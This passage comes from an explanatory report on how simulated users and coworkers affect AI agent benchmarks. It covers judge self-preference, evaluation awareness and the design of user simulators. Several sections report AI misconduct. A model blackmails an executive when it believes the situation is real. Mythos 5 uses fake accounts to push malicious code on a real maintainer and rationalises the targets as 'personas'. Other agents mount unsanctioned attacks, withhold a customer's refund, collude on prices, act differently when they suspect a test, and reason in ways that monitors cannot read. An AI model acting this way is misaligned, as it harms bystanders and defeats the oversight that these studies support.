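Other research is less reassuring, because it suggests that models can be too lenient when they judge their own outputs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge outputs against criteria that a program can verify, such as avoiding commas or passing a code test. They measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as met. They then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its rate for outputs from unrelated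 models, so a ratio above 1 means that the judge favours itself. On code, most of the ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. On instructions such as avoiding commas, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two significantly so.

GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it is because it starts from a low base. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it rarely overrated any model. The ratio may also compare different kinds of failure, since a model that programs well fails mostly on hard problems, where its mistakes are also hard to spot. However, Pombal and colleagues report that the favouritism persists when they account for difficulty. They also found that it can extend to other models from the judge's family, and that it skewed scores by up to 10 points on a test of medical advice.

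Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, show that difficult questions can make judges seem to favour their own answers more than they do. They repeated four earlier experiments in which judges chose between two answers and often preferred their own wrong one. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. If the judge prefers that answer just as often, the cause is uncertainty about the question, not favouritism. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. Some favouritism remained. One Gemma model, for instance, still preferred its own wrong answers by 22.9 percentage points more than other models' wrong answers.

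Most of these experiments use outputs that carry a model's style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the style by having ten models each choose 20 of 200 ready-made story elements. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. The average preference for a model's own choices was 0.003 points, after the team adjusted for selection quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

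Models' preference for their own work is probably weaker than early research suggested, but it still exists. It is a bigger concern for simulated people than for graders, because a grader can check a list of specific requirements, while a simulated customer usually gives an overall rating. The preference can also extend to other models that function similarly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), an experiment on judges' preferences for their own model family, cites earlier work in which judges favoured such models.

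### Can a model tell that it is dealing with itself?

Models usually fail to identify which model wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models read texts by the same ten models and picked the author of each from a list. They were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. At least 94% of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. When asked only whether they had written a text themselves, most models did worse than they would have by always answering no.

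Yet models react to their own text in ways they may not be able to report. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is lower when a model is more certain of the next word. Five models read answers to the same 20 questions, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. For Llama-3.1-70B, this held even when its text appeared as a message from the user, which is closer to how a coworker's email reaches an agent. The difference was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

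A persona doesn't necessarily hide which model wrote a text. The five models still had the lowest entropy on their own text when all of them were playing a pirate or a scientist. In a separate experiment, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B one-sentence news summaries it had written in various roles and asked whether it was the author. The model put the probability at 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian and 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. It also readily claimed summaries by its own base model, so it may have been recognising its usual voice more than its authorship. Most simulated coworkers write more like the librarian, in the polite, businesslike tone of office email, which should make it easier for an agent to recognise a copy of itself than if the copy were playing a colourful character.

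Nobody has shown that this kind of recognition changes how an agent treats a colleague. Lower entropy means the model predicts the next words with more confidence, which is not the same as trusting the sender.

Labels do affect scores. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with each selection labelled as either the judge's own or another language model's. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges gave them higher scores.

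Labels can affect cooperation too, although less predictably. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two different models played 20 rounds of a game in which each received 10 points per round and could put some into a common pool. Some prompts said that the opponent was another AI agent, and others falsely said that it was the same model. When both players were told to pursue the common good, all four models tested contributed less if they thought they were playing a copy, by between 0.4 and 2.8 points per round. When both were told to be selfish, all four contributed more, by between 2.0 and 3.3 points. But these differences shrank to about 0.6 points or less, with no consistent direction, when the prompts were reworded and no longer repeated the opponent's name or asked the models to explain each move.

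A designer can avoid such effects by not telling simulated colleagues which model they are dealing with. The colleagues can still recognize the model from its style, which is harder to prevent.

### When two models talk for a long time

In longer conversations, similar models can also amplify each other's habits. *Attractor States* describes Anthropic's observation that more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy answered the other's friendliness with slightly more of its own. An office task gives the conversation more direction, but a simulated manager who answers warmth with more warmth would still become easier to deal with as the day went on.

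In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, models debated 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns. When copies of one model debated each other, the conversations ended up in a style typical of that model, whatever the subject. This happened whether the copies had opposing or neutral roles.

Pairing different models doesn't make them independent either. In mixed debates, the models moved towards each other's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 pulled its partners strongly towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano readily adopted its partners' style. If a simulated coworker adapts that readily, its manner will depend on which agent it is talking to. Two agents tested with the same persona and simulator model would then face noticeably different coworkers, and part of the difference in their scores would come from how strongly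 each agent influences the coworker.

An agent can even abandon its own role and mirror its conversation partner. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, studied more than 2,500 conversations between agents with different roles, most of them in business transactions. Agents abandoned their roles in this way in up to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and setting. Models with advanced reasoning still did so in 32.8%. The problem arose mostly after seven or more turns, and requiring structured replies reduced it to 9%. The danger is probably smaller in CoworkerBench, where few coworkers are likely to exchange that many messages with the agent.

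Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that people keep a conversation on course in a way that models don't. This suggests a similarity among all language models, which swapping one simulator for another can't detect. If language models understand one another better than people understand them, scores would rise in every column of the CoworkerBench table, and the matched pairs wouldn't stand out. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.2 passed more tasks with most general-purpose simulators than with people, whichever company had made the simulators. This is consistent with a general advantage, but the simulators' fuller and more polite answers could produce the same result. To separate a general advantage from one for similar models, researchers would have to test several agents with several simulator models and with people on the same tasks.

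## Do agents treat simulated people as they would treat real ones?

An agent that recognises a colleague as a language model may conclude that no real person can get hurt. If it then copies the colleague's salary into a public folder, the test records carelessness that the agent might never show towards a real colleague. But the agent may instead conclude that someone is grading its conduct, and guard the salary more carefully than it would in an ordinary job.

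Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measure these two suspicions separately. They call the suspicion that the surroundings are fake "simulation awareness", and it can make a test overstate misconduct. They reserve "evaluation awareness" for the suspicion of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the agent behaves as intended, and this can make a test understate misconduct. An agent in a simulated office may suspect both, so knowing that it was suspicious isn't enough to tell whether its score is too good or too bad.

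### Blackmail when the model called the scenario real

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 test by Anthropic, a model reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and that the model is going to be replaced. In one version, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test.

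The model, not the researchers, classified each run as real or a test, and whatever led it to one conclusion may also have affected what it did next. Anthropic's result therefore doesn't prove that the model behaves well only when it thinks it is being watched. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of 100 runs happen to be careful and half hasty. The model calls the scenario a test in 90% of the careful runs and 10% of the hasty ones. It resorts to blackmail in 1% of the careful runs and 60% of the hasty ones, regardless of whether it calls the scenario a test. The blackmail rate would then be about 54% in the "real" runs and 7% in the "test" runs, almost exactly what Anthropic found.

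Leaning towards blackmail could also lead a model to call the situation real, rather than the reverse, because the threat makes no sense otherwise. A model may also write that the situation is real without believing it.

Researchers can better test whether a model's suspicion affects its behaviour by changing that suspicion directly. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) edited models' reasoning to add or remove the thought that they were in an alignment test. Covert misbehaviour became less common when they added the thought and more common when they removed it. For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic dampened the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test, and misconduct rose in some cases. Suspicion therefore probably causes at least part of the 48.6-percentage-point gap in the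 blackmail figures, but neither experiment shows how much.

### Suspicion in the latest models

Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic called the rate for its successor, Mythos 5, significant and said the model didn't always state its suspicion.

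For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used a more demanding measure. An investigator model with access to the agent's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the agent treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic estimates neither how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour nor in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether suspicion made the model refuse to leak a file, for example, or only add a sentence about the test to an answer it would have given anyway.

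UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports an even higher figure. In a pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two percentages don't contradict each other, since the tests were different and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it.

The same AISI research gives a reason to distrust low counts of evaluation awareness. Most counts depend on the reasoning a model writes down, and models can increasingly reason without writing. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to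 keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do it without being told to. Still, an agent that never mentions a test may have noticed one. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

More realistic simulated people would remove only some of the clues that an agent is in a test, because the agent can also find clues in the computer system it works on. *Updates on AISI's work* describes how UK AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off part of its own research platform in April 2026. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the Institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the Institute's research.

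### The software maintainer

In July 2026 an agent under test described the real people it was dealing with as simulated, the reverse of the usual mistake. AISI had set several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the open internet available and the developers' cyber safeguards turned off. Claude Mythos 5 decided to get in through a public software project belonging to people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It submitted a malicious change and used fake accounts to press a maintainer to approve it. He refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

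This was the worst case but not the only one. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those 10 runs were by Mythos 5, which attempted 43 in all, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An error in the set-up also contributed, because the instructions ruled out the intended route and left the agent almost no legitimate way to succeed.

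In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so an obvious explanation for the attack is that it believed nobody real was there. Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) that in August, AISI's researchers weren't yet sure how far it had believed this. They then tested the explanation by replaying the run.

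Agents on long tasks periodically replace their transcript with a summary and continue from that. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise, and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

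Adding facts to the summary about who would get hurt changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. After about four additions, it said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the team observed. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

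Anthropic replayed the same run and got a result that seems to conflict with this. When replays started from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. When replays started from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in 2% of them, and in 5% when the transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports these figures and Anthropic's suggestion that the model had built up a kind of "momentum".

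The timing probably explains most of the difference, since AISI's replays started when the malicious change was ready to send. The edits also differed, in that AISI gave the model facts about the maintainer, while Anthropic's early edit made the model appear to have already worried about harming people. A model tends to continue in the direction of its own reasoning, so the drop to 13% may be due as much to that inserted worry as to believing that the maintainer existed.

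### Was the suspicion a cause or an excuse?

The 16 additions did not slow Mythos 5 down, as they should have if it had kept attacking because it took the maintainer for a simulated person. Its suspicion therefore looks more like an excuse, at least late in the run. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the answer that he was not. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file.

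Anthropic has changed its mind on a similar question. In July it disclosed that its models had attacked real systems during other hacking exercises, and said the models appeared to believe the targets were simulated. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had written. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 had repeatedly interpreted signs of the real internet as part of a simulation. Other copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

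An agent's belief about whether its target is real can still affect what it does. Mythos 5 stopped in Anthropic's replays of that incident once the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, although it carried on in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise allowed this. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

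The replays also have a weakness that is hard to avoid. They tell a model that a simulated person is real, so a model that distrusts the added facts is right. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to mean much. Mythos 5 voiced such doubts less, but its answers to direct questions can't prove that it believed the added facts while it was attacking.

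Järviniemi and colleagues found no evidence either way on whether the pattern extends beyond hacking exercises. Unlike an agent preparing a board presentation, an agent told to break into a network has a reason to treat the people around it as obstacles. But Mythos 5 wrote that a real person was fake, so a developer who finds that an agent deceived a simulated colleague in an office test can't dismiss the deception on the grounds that the agent wrote that she was fake.

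### Do more convincing simulations help?

AISI then built a broader test with Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one model, the auditor, plays the people and makes up the results of everything the agent does. AISI placed eight agents in 100 invented hacking exercises and recorded whether they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The researchers also checked the agents' reasoning for statements that the results of their actions were made up.

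| Agent under test | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra attacked more than earlier OpenAI models did, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) first reported. It also nearly always recognized the simulation, so it might have held back against real people. Its instructions didn't allow the attacks, though, even in a simulation. Mythos 5 doesn't fit the explanation that agents attack because they recognize the simulation, since it attacked most often but rarely stated that anything was fabricated.

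The newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to suspect an alignment evaluation. Mythos 5 voiced that suspicion in 2% of runs, though when asked afterwards it at least partly identified the purpose in 45%. The newer models' better conduct could therefore reflect better training or a better ability to recognise tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic leans towards training, while AISI won't rule out test awareness. Anthropic's evidence is that additional alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a test it had held back from training, though a model may recognise a held-back test too.

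Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which both organisations tested, behaved very differently in the two simulations. In Anthropic's replica of its own earlier incident, they took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. In AISI's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in at most 1% of runs. The tasks and definitions of harm differed, so the gap doesn't measure realism. But in Anthropic's replica, the two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which could have raised their rate. In AISI's exercises, suspicion of an alignment test could have lowered it.

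Developers are trying to make the simulations harder to spot. Version 2.0 of Petri, released in January 2026, added a classifier that checks the auditor's messages and invented results for realism before the agent sees them. With this and more plausible scenarios, Claude models voiced less suspicion, but still voiced some. A test's author also needs to know whether misconduct changed as suspicion fell. If misconduct rises, the old simulation was understating it. If misconduct falls, the agent had been behaving worse because it thought the people were fake. If misconduct stays the same, the suspicion probably had little effect, unless the agent was still suspicious and had only stopped mentioning it.

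### A shop with real customers

Tests among real people avoid part of this problem, and one pair of experiments allows a rough comparison. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, published *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson) in February 2025. In this test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the job ended with $844. The model was also erratic, and in one run it mistook the continuing daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

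A month later, in *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a similar job running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month and lost money. Employees could message it on Slack. After one asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, Claudius began stocking what it called "specialty metal items", which it sold at a loss. Others persuaded it to give them discount codes. It also gave staff 25% off, although nearly all its customers were staff. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced an end to the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

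On the other hand, Claudius passed up easy profits. Someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Around 1 April it insisted that it would deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools and reported to an AI chief executive. The shop mostly made money, but customers kept testing it. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, and the agents liked the idea until someone mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who got their own machine, persuaded its agent to give away most of its stock, including a PlayStation.

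We can't conclude that real people are much harder on an agent than simulated ones, because almost everything else differed too.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Several models, usually five runs each | Claude Sonnet 3.7, one run |
| Customers | A formula that turns price, season and weather into sales | Employees who could bargain, joke and complain |
| Customers' motives | None | Some wanted a snack, others wanted to see what would happen |
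| Suppliers | A language model answers the agent's emails | Andon Labs staff, without the agent knowing |
| Stock | Mostly ordinary vending goods | Almost anything a customer asked for |
| Physical work | A program | Andon Labs staff |
| Time | Simulated days that pass as the agent works | About a month of real time |
| Money | Simulated | Real |

The row on customers matters most. Vending-Bench represents customers with a formula instead of simulating them as it would coworkers or callers, so none of them can ask for a discount. Claudius's main weakness was that it gave in to people who asked nicely. The comparison therefore shows what a test misses when it leaves out conversation, but it is little evidence of whether a well-made simulated employee would have got the same discounts. The employees weren't typical customers either. They worked for the company that had made the agent, knew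 that the shop was an experiment, and had more fun when it failed. Customers in an ordinary shop would probably haggle less and care more about getting their order.

An agent may not believe its customers are real even when they are. Claudius could have suspected a test, and its wholesaler was in fact staged. But it had no reason to doubt that a customer who asked for a tungsten cube would really receive one.

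Results from a later version of the simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, suggest that the agent itself behaves differently toward simulated people. This version added customers who ask for refunds and dishonest suppliers. Agents had instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a $3.50 refund, then decided to keep the money. It also agreed on prices with competing agents. Andon Labs noticed that the model sometimes wrote as if it knew it was in a game.

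One Claude model gave real employees discounts they weren't owed, while another, Opus 4.6, withheld a refund from a simulated customer. Opus 4.6 may have acted differently because it suspected the customer was simulated, because it had been told to do whatever it takes, or because of the year of training between the two models. Running Opus 4.6 in the office shop with the same instruction would have helped to separate these causes, but real employees might have been denied refunds.

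## How can simulated people be improved and checked?

Prompting a model to act more like a person has worked poorly so far. One such prompt lowered a simulator's User-Sim Index, and a prompt in Huang's pushback study removed some misplaced objections but left others. Developers trained all these models to be assistants, and a few lines of instruction don't undo that. Some researchers therefore train a separate model to play the human.

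### Training a model to be the user

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a model called UserLM on the human side of 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT. They started from an 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3, which had not been trained as an assistant. GPT-4o summarised in general terms what each person had wanted. UserLM then learned to predict the person's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to write an end marker where the person had stopped replying.

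UserLM stays in role much better than a prompted assistant. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and would like to hear the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question about 61% of the time, and UserLM about 6%. A program that detects AI-written text rated UserLM's messages 80% likely to be human-written on average, compared with 3% for GPT-4o's messages and 90% for messages from real people. An agent might therefore be less likely to notice that UserLM is a model, though nobody tested this.

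As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on maths and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower score as more realistic. But no people attempted these tasks, so it could be too low, and UserLM has faults that would reduce it. UserLM conveyed about 76% of the information in its task, while the GPT models conveyed about 85%. It also made demands that weren't in the task, such as naming a function "rabbit", at a rate of 43.8%, compared with 1.1% for GPT-4o. Real customers add demands too, but in a test with a single correct ending, an invented demand can cause good work to be marked as a failure. UserLM also needed extra filters on its output, and it may produce more toxic language than an assistant would.

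Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *HumanLM* that copying people's wording teaches a model the wrong thing, because people can express the same disagreement bluntly or sarcastically. Their model learns to describe a person's state of mind, including beliefs, goals, stance and emotion, and to reason about it before replying. During training, a judge model compares these descriptions with what the real person wrote and rewards close matches.

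They also trained a model that only imitated wording. It got people's tone right but often wrote too much and took the opposite view. It scored 6.5 out of 100 for matching the main points of real replies, while the same model without any such training scored 9.5. HumanLM scored 13.2, and beat the best alternative by an average of 16.3% across six datasets. On emails from the energy company Enron, the dataset closest to office work, HumanLM scored 6.7 and the best alternative scored 5.9.

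HumanLM also did best when 111 participants each wrote a reply to a Reddit post and compared it with three simulated replies. Its reply was closest for 41.4% of them, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for its two rivals. However, other models did better on about a fifth of the measures of state of mind. A larger limitation is that HumanLM learns from examples that each pair one message with one recorded reply. These teach it what people tend to say, but not directly how a reply would have changed if the message had been different, which effect fidelity requires.

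*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches in a 9-billion-parameter model. The model learns first from human messages, then from people's notes on why they sent a message and what they thought of the answer. It also practises 13 awkward habits found in real conversations, such as changing the requirements partway through or failing to answer a clarifying question. In customer-support scenarios with fixed facts, it earns rewards for showing the right habit at a natural moment without contradicting those facts.

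Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent passed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks when people played the customer and 82.4% to 84.4% when the customer was one of three leading general-purpose models. With purpose-trained simulators, including MIMESIS, the pass rate was within 10.3 percentage points of the rate with people. However, the Sim2Real experiment found the same 63.6% for an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that result, the simulators faced a stronger agent than the people did, and the comparison can't show which simulator is closest to people.

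They also used MIMESIS to train agents. In tests with nine unfamiliar simulators, these agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, but a test with people would be more convincing. MIMESIS also seems not to stay consistent with the particular person it is simulating. Zhou and colleagues scored it at 61 out of 100 for preserving individual users' goals, requirements and manner, while five prompted simulators scored 74 to 84.

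### Making the agent ask for information, or earn it

Jain and Sandhu found that simulated customers often don't wait for the agent's questions, even when told to. A program that controls disclosure, like Bank-World's, works for facts that a colleague would give to anyone who asked, such as an account number, but it doesn't cover what people tell only those they trust.

*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) deals with that case in simulated users of AI companions. Each character has a list of things it might say, divided into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. What it may reveal depends on which of five levels its trust in the agent has reached. If the agent accurately names a feeling, trust reaches "felt heard", and if the agent keeps this up for at least two exchanges, trust reaches "felt safe". If the agent lectures,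 trust drops by one level and the character becomes guarded about whatever it was going to say. A character may still withhold something after trust reaches the level that allows it to be revealed.

A simulated coworker could follow similar rules. She might give a sales figure to anyone who asks, but admit her doubts about it only to an agent that has already kept something confidential. Her openness would then depend on how the agent behaves, which isn't possible if she discloses information at a fixed rate.

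Liu and colleagues trained a model to apply the mechanism itself. A program enforced the rules while other models generated example conversations, and the trained model then had to follow the rules without the program. Real conversations alone couldn't teach this, because the AI companion had behaved well in only 2.28% of the rated ones. When the generated conversations were left out of training, the gating almost entirely disappeared. The real conversations mainly made the model sound more like a person.

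When Liu and colleagues removed each character's disclosure rules from the training data, the ranking of 12 agents changed more than it did in a simple rerun, although the agents' individual scores did not detectably change. When they instead prompted GPT-5.1 to play the users, the ranking barely changed but every score rose. Developers therefore have to check both the ranking and the level of the scores, because one can be wrong even when the other is right.

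The released simulator's results correlated at 0.993 with the benchmark's published leaderboard. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the leaderboard came from a simulator with the same mechanism, not from people. At the two highest levels of trust, the rules also make a bland reply reduce trust in the agent more than a lecture does, which seems backwards.

A stricter character can also withhold information that the agent has properly asked for, which Jain and Sandhu also count as a role violation. Across their seven simulator models, how well a model waited to be asked had almost no correlation (0.07) with how well it played the rest of the role, so a developer who fixes premature disclosure still has to check everything else.

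### Characters who know too much

A designer can keep a fact from a simulated colleague by leaving it out of the prompt, as in SWE-CoWork. General knowledge is harder to remove, because the model playing a marketing manager can also program.

In one session described by Zhou and colleagues, a user wanted an on-screen aiming aid for a computer game. The real user complained that it was "just like not updating". GPT-5.6 Terra, playing the same user, told the agent which programming mistake to fix and in which file, even though its instructions described the user as a gamer with no coding background. Across all sessions, its messages contained code 3.46 times as often as those of real users. An agent that can't find its own mistakes would look better with this simulated user than with the real one.

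In the τ-bench family, each simulated customer's instructions list what the customer knows and doesn't know, and forbid inventing the rest. A grader can at least check whether the simulated customer followed them. The best evidence of an actual improvement is UserLM's restraint in the multiple-choice test, but UserLM has trouble sticking to its task. Tight limits also make conversations less realistic. If a simulated finance director knows only the two facts a task requires, it must respond to any other sensible question by inventing an answer or claiming not to know something any real finance director would know.

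Characters can also gain knowledge by accident when a model writes their descriptions from old records. In one session that Zhou and colleagues used, an agent had chosen two speech programs for a voice assistant, but the model that summarised the session listed both as the user's own requirements. A simulated user with that description would demand those programs from every later agent, even one that had found something better.

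### Ten deliberate faults

Developers need to be able to tell whether such changes have improved a simulator, and the existing scores are not very good at this. For *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues put ten faults into simulated users, and the Sim2Real measures detected none of them. GPT-5.6 Terra replayed real users' sessions with new agents, both with and without a fault. A set of measures counted as detecting a fault if at least one of them was reliably lower for the faulty replays than for the sound ones.

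The table shows which faults the three other existing sets of measures detected.

| Fault | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's mistakes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Grudge | Stays dissatisfied however good the work | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Approval of broken work | Accepts errors and gaps | Detected | Missed | Missed |
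| Early stop | Leaves about halfway through | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Wrong goal | Wants a similar but different product | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Lost requirements | Forgets firm conditions | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Changed manner | Writes in another style | Detected | Missed | Detected |
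| Changed language | Switches language after the first message | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Debugging | Does technical work for the agent | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Total detected | | 6 | 5 | 6 |

None of these measures detects favouritism, probably because each conversation looks normal by itself. A customer who forgives a mistake may simply be forgiving, and the problem appears only when the same customer doesn't forgive another agent. This limitation matters for any test whose simulator model may favour agents that resemble it.

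Some measures even gave faulty simulated users higher scores than sound ones. Zhou and colleagues compared groups of 100 sessions with sound users to groups with users who approved broken work. VISTA's three measures gave the sound users the higher score in at most 1% of comparisons. Users who approve everything stay polite and on topic, so they lose few points on a measure of consistency.

Faulty replays are hard to spot by reading the conversations. Human raters who saw a sound and a faulty replay side by side identified the faulty one with 56% accuracy, counting "unsure" as half right, compared with 50% for guessing.

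### Agents, populations and individuals

Zhou and colleagues propose a new set of measures, which detected all ten faults. This result is less independent than the others, because the same team chose the faults and designed the measures. The measures are also much better at comparing large groups of conversations than at sorting individual ones. At a threshold that accepted 5% of replays with a wrong goal, manner or similar fault, the best measure accepted only 10% of the sound replays.

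The measures work on three levels. The highest level is whether simulated users rank agents in the right order. A judge model labels each reaction, and an agent's satisfaction score is

(acceptances + endings − corrections − rejections) / (all labelled reactions + endings)

The resulting ranking is compared with one based on real users' reactions. A simulated user can misjudge the agents' work. In one pair of replays, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered both images and another delivered only text prompts for creating them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

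On the population level, the question is whether simulated users as a group behave like real ones. The measures cover the kinds of request they make, the length and style of their messages, how much of the information comes from them, and how they react to errors. The reaction to errors is the closest to effect fidelity:

Score = 100 × (1 − |Δ simulated − Δ real| / 2)

Here Δ is how much more often users respond negatively after an error than after a turn without one. The scale is generous, since a simulator would still score 80 out of 100 if errors raised real users' rate of negative responses by 40 percentage points and had no effect on simulated users.

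The individual level concerns whether a simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents. In one replay, the simulated user was supposed to want an 8K image. It noticed that the agent had delivered a much smaller one but approved it anyway. The real user had asked for 8K repeatedly and never dropped the requirement.

Zhou and colleagues applied these measures to six simulators, using 351 real sessions from 348 people writing in 23 languages. The ranking included nine agents. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for the three levels.

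| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a user profile | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a user profile | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Luna with a user profile | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

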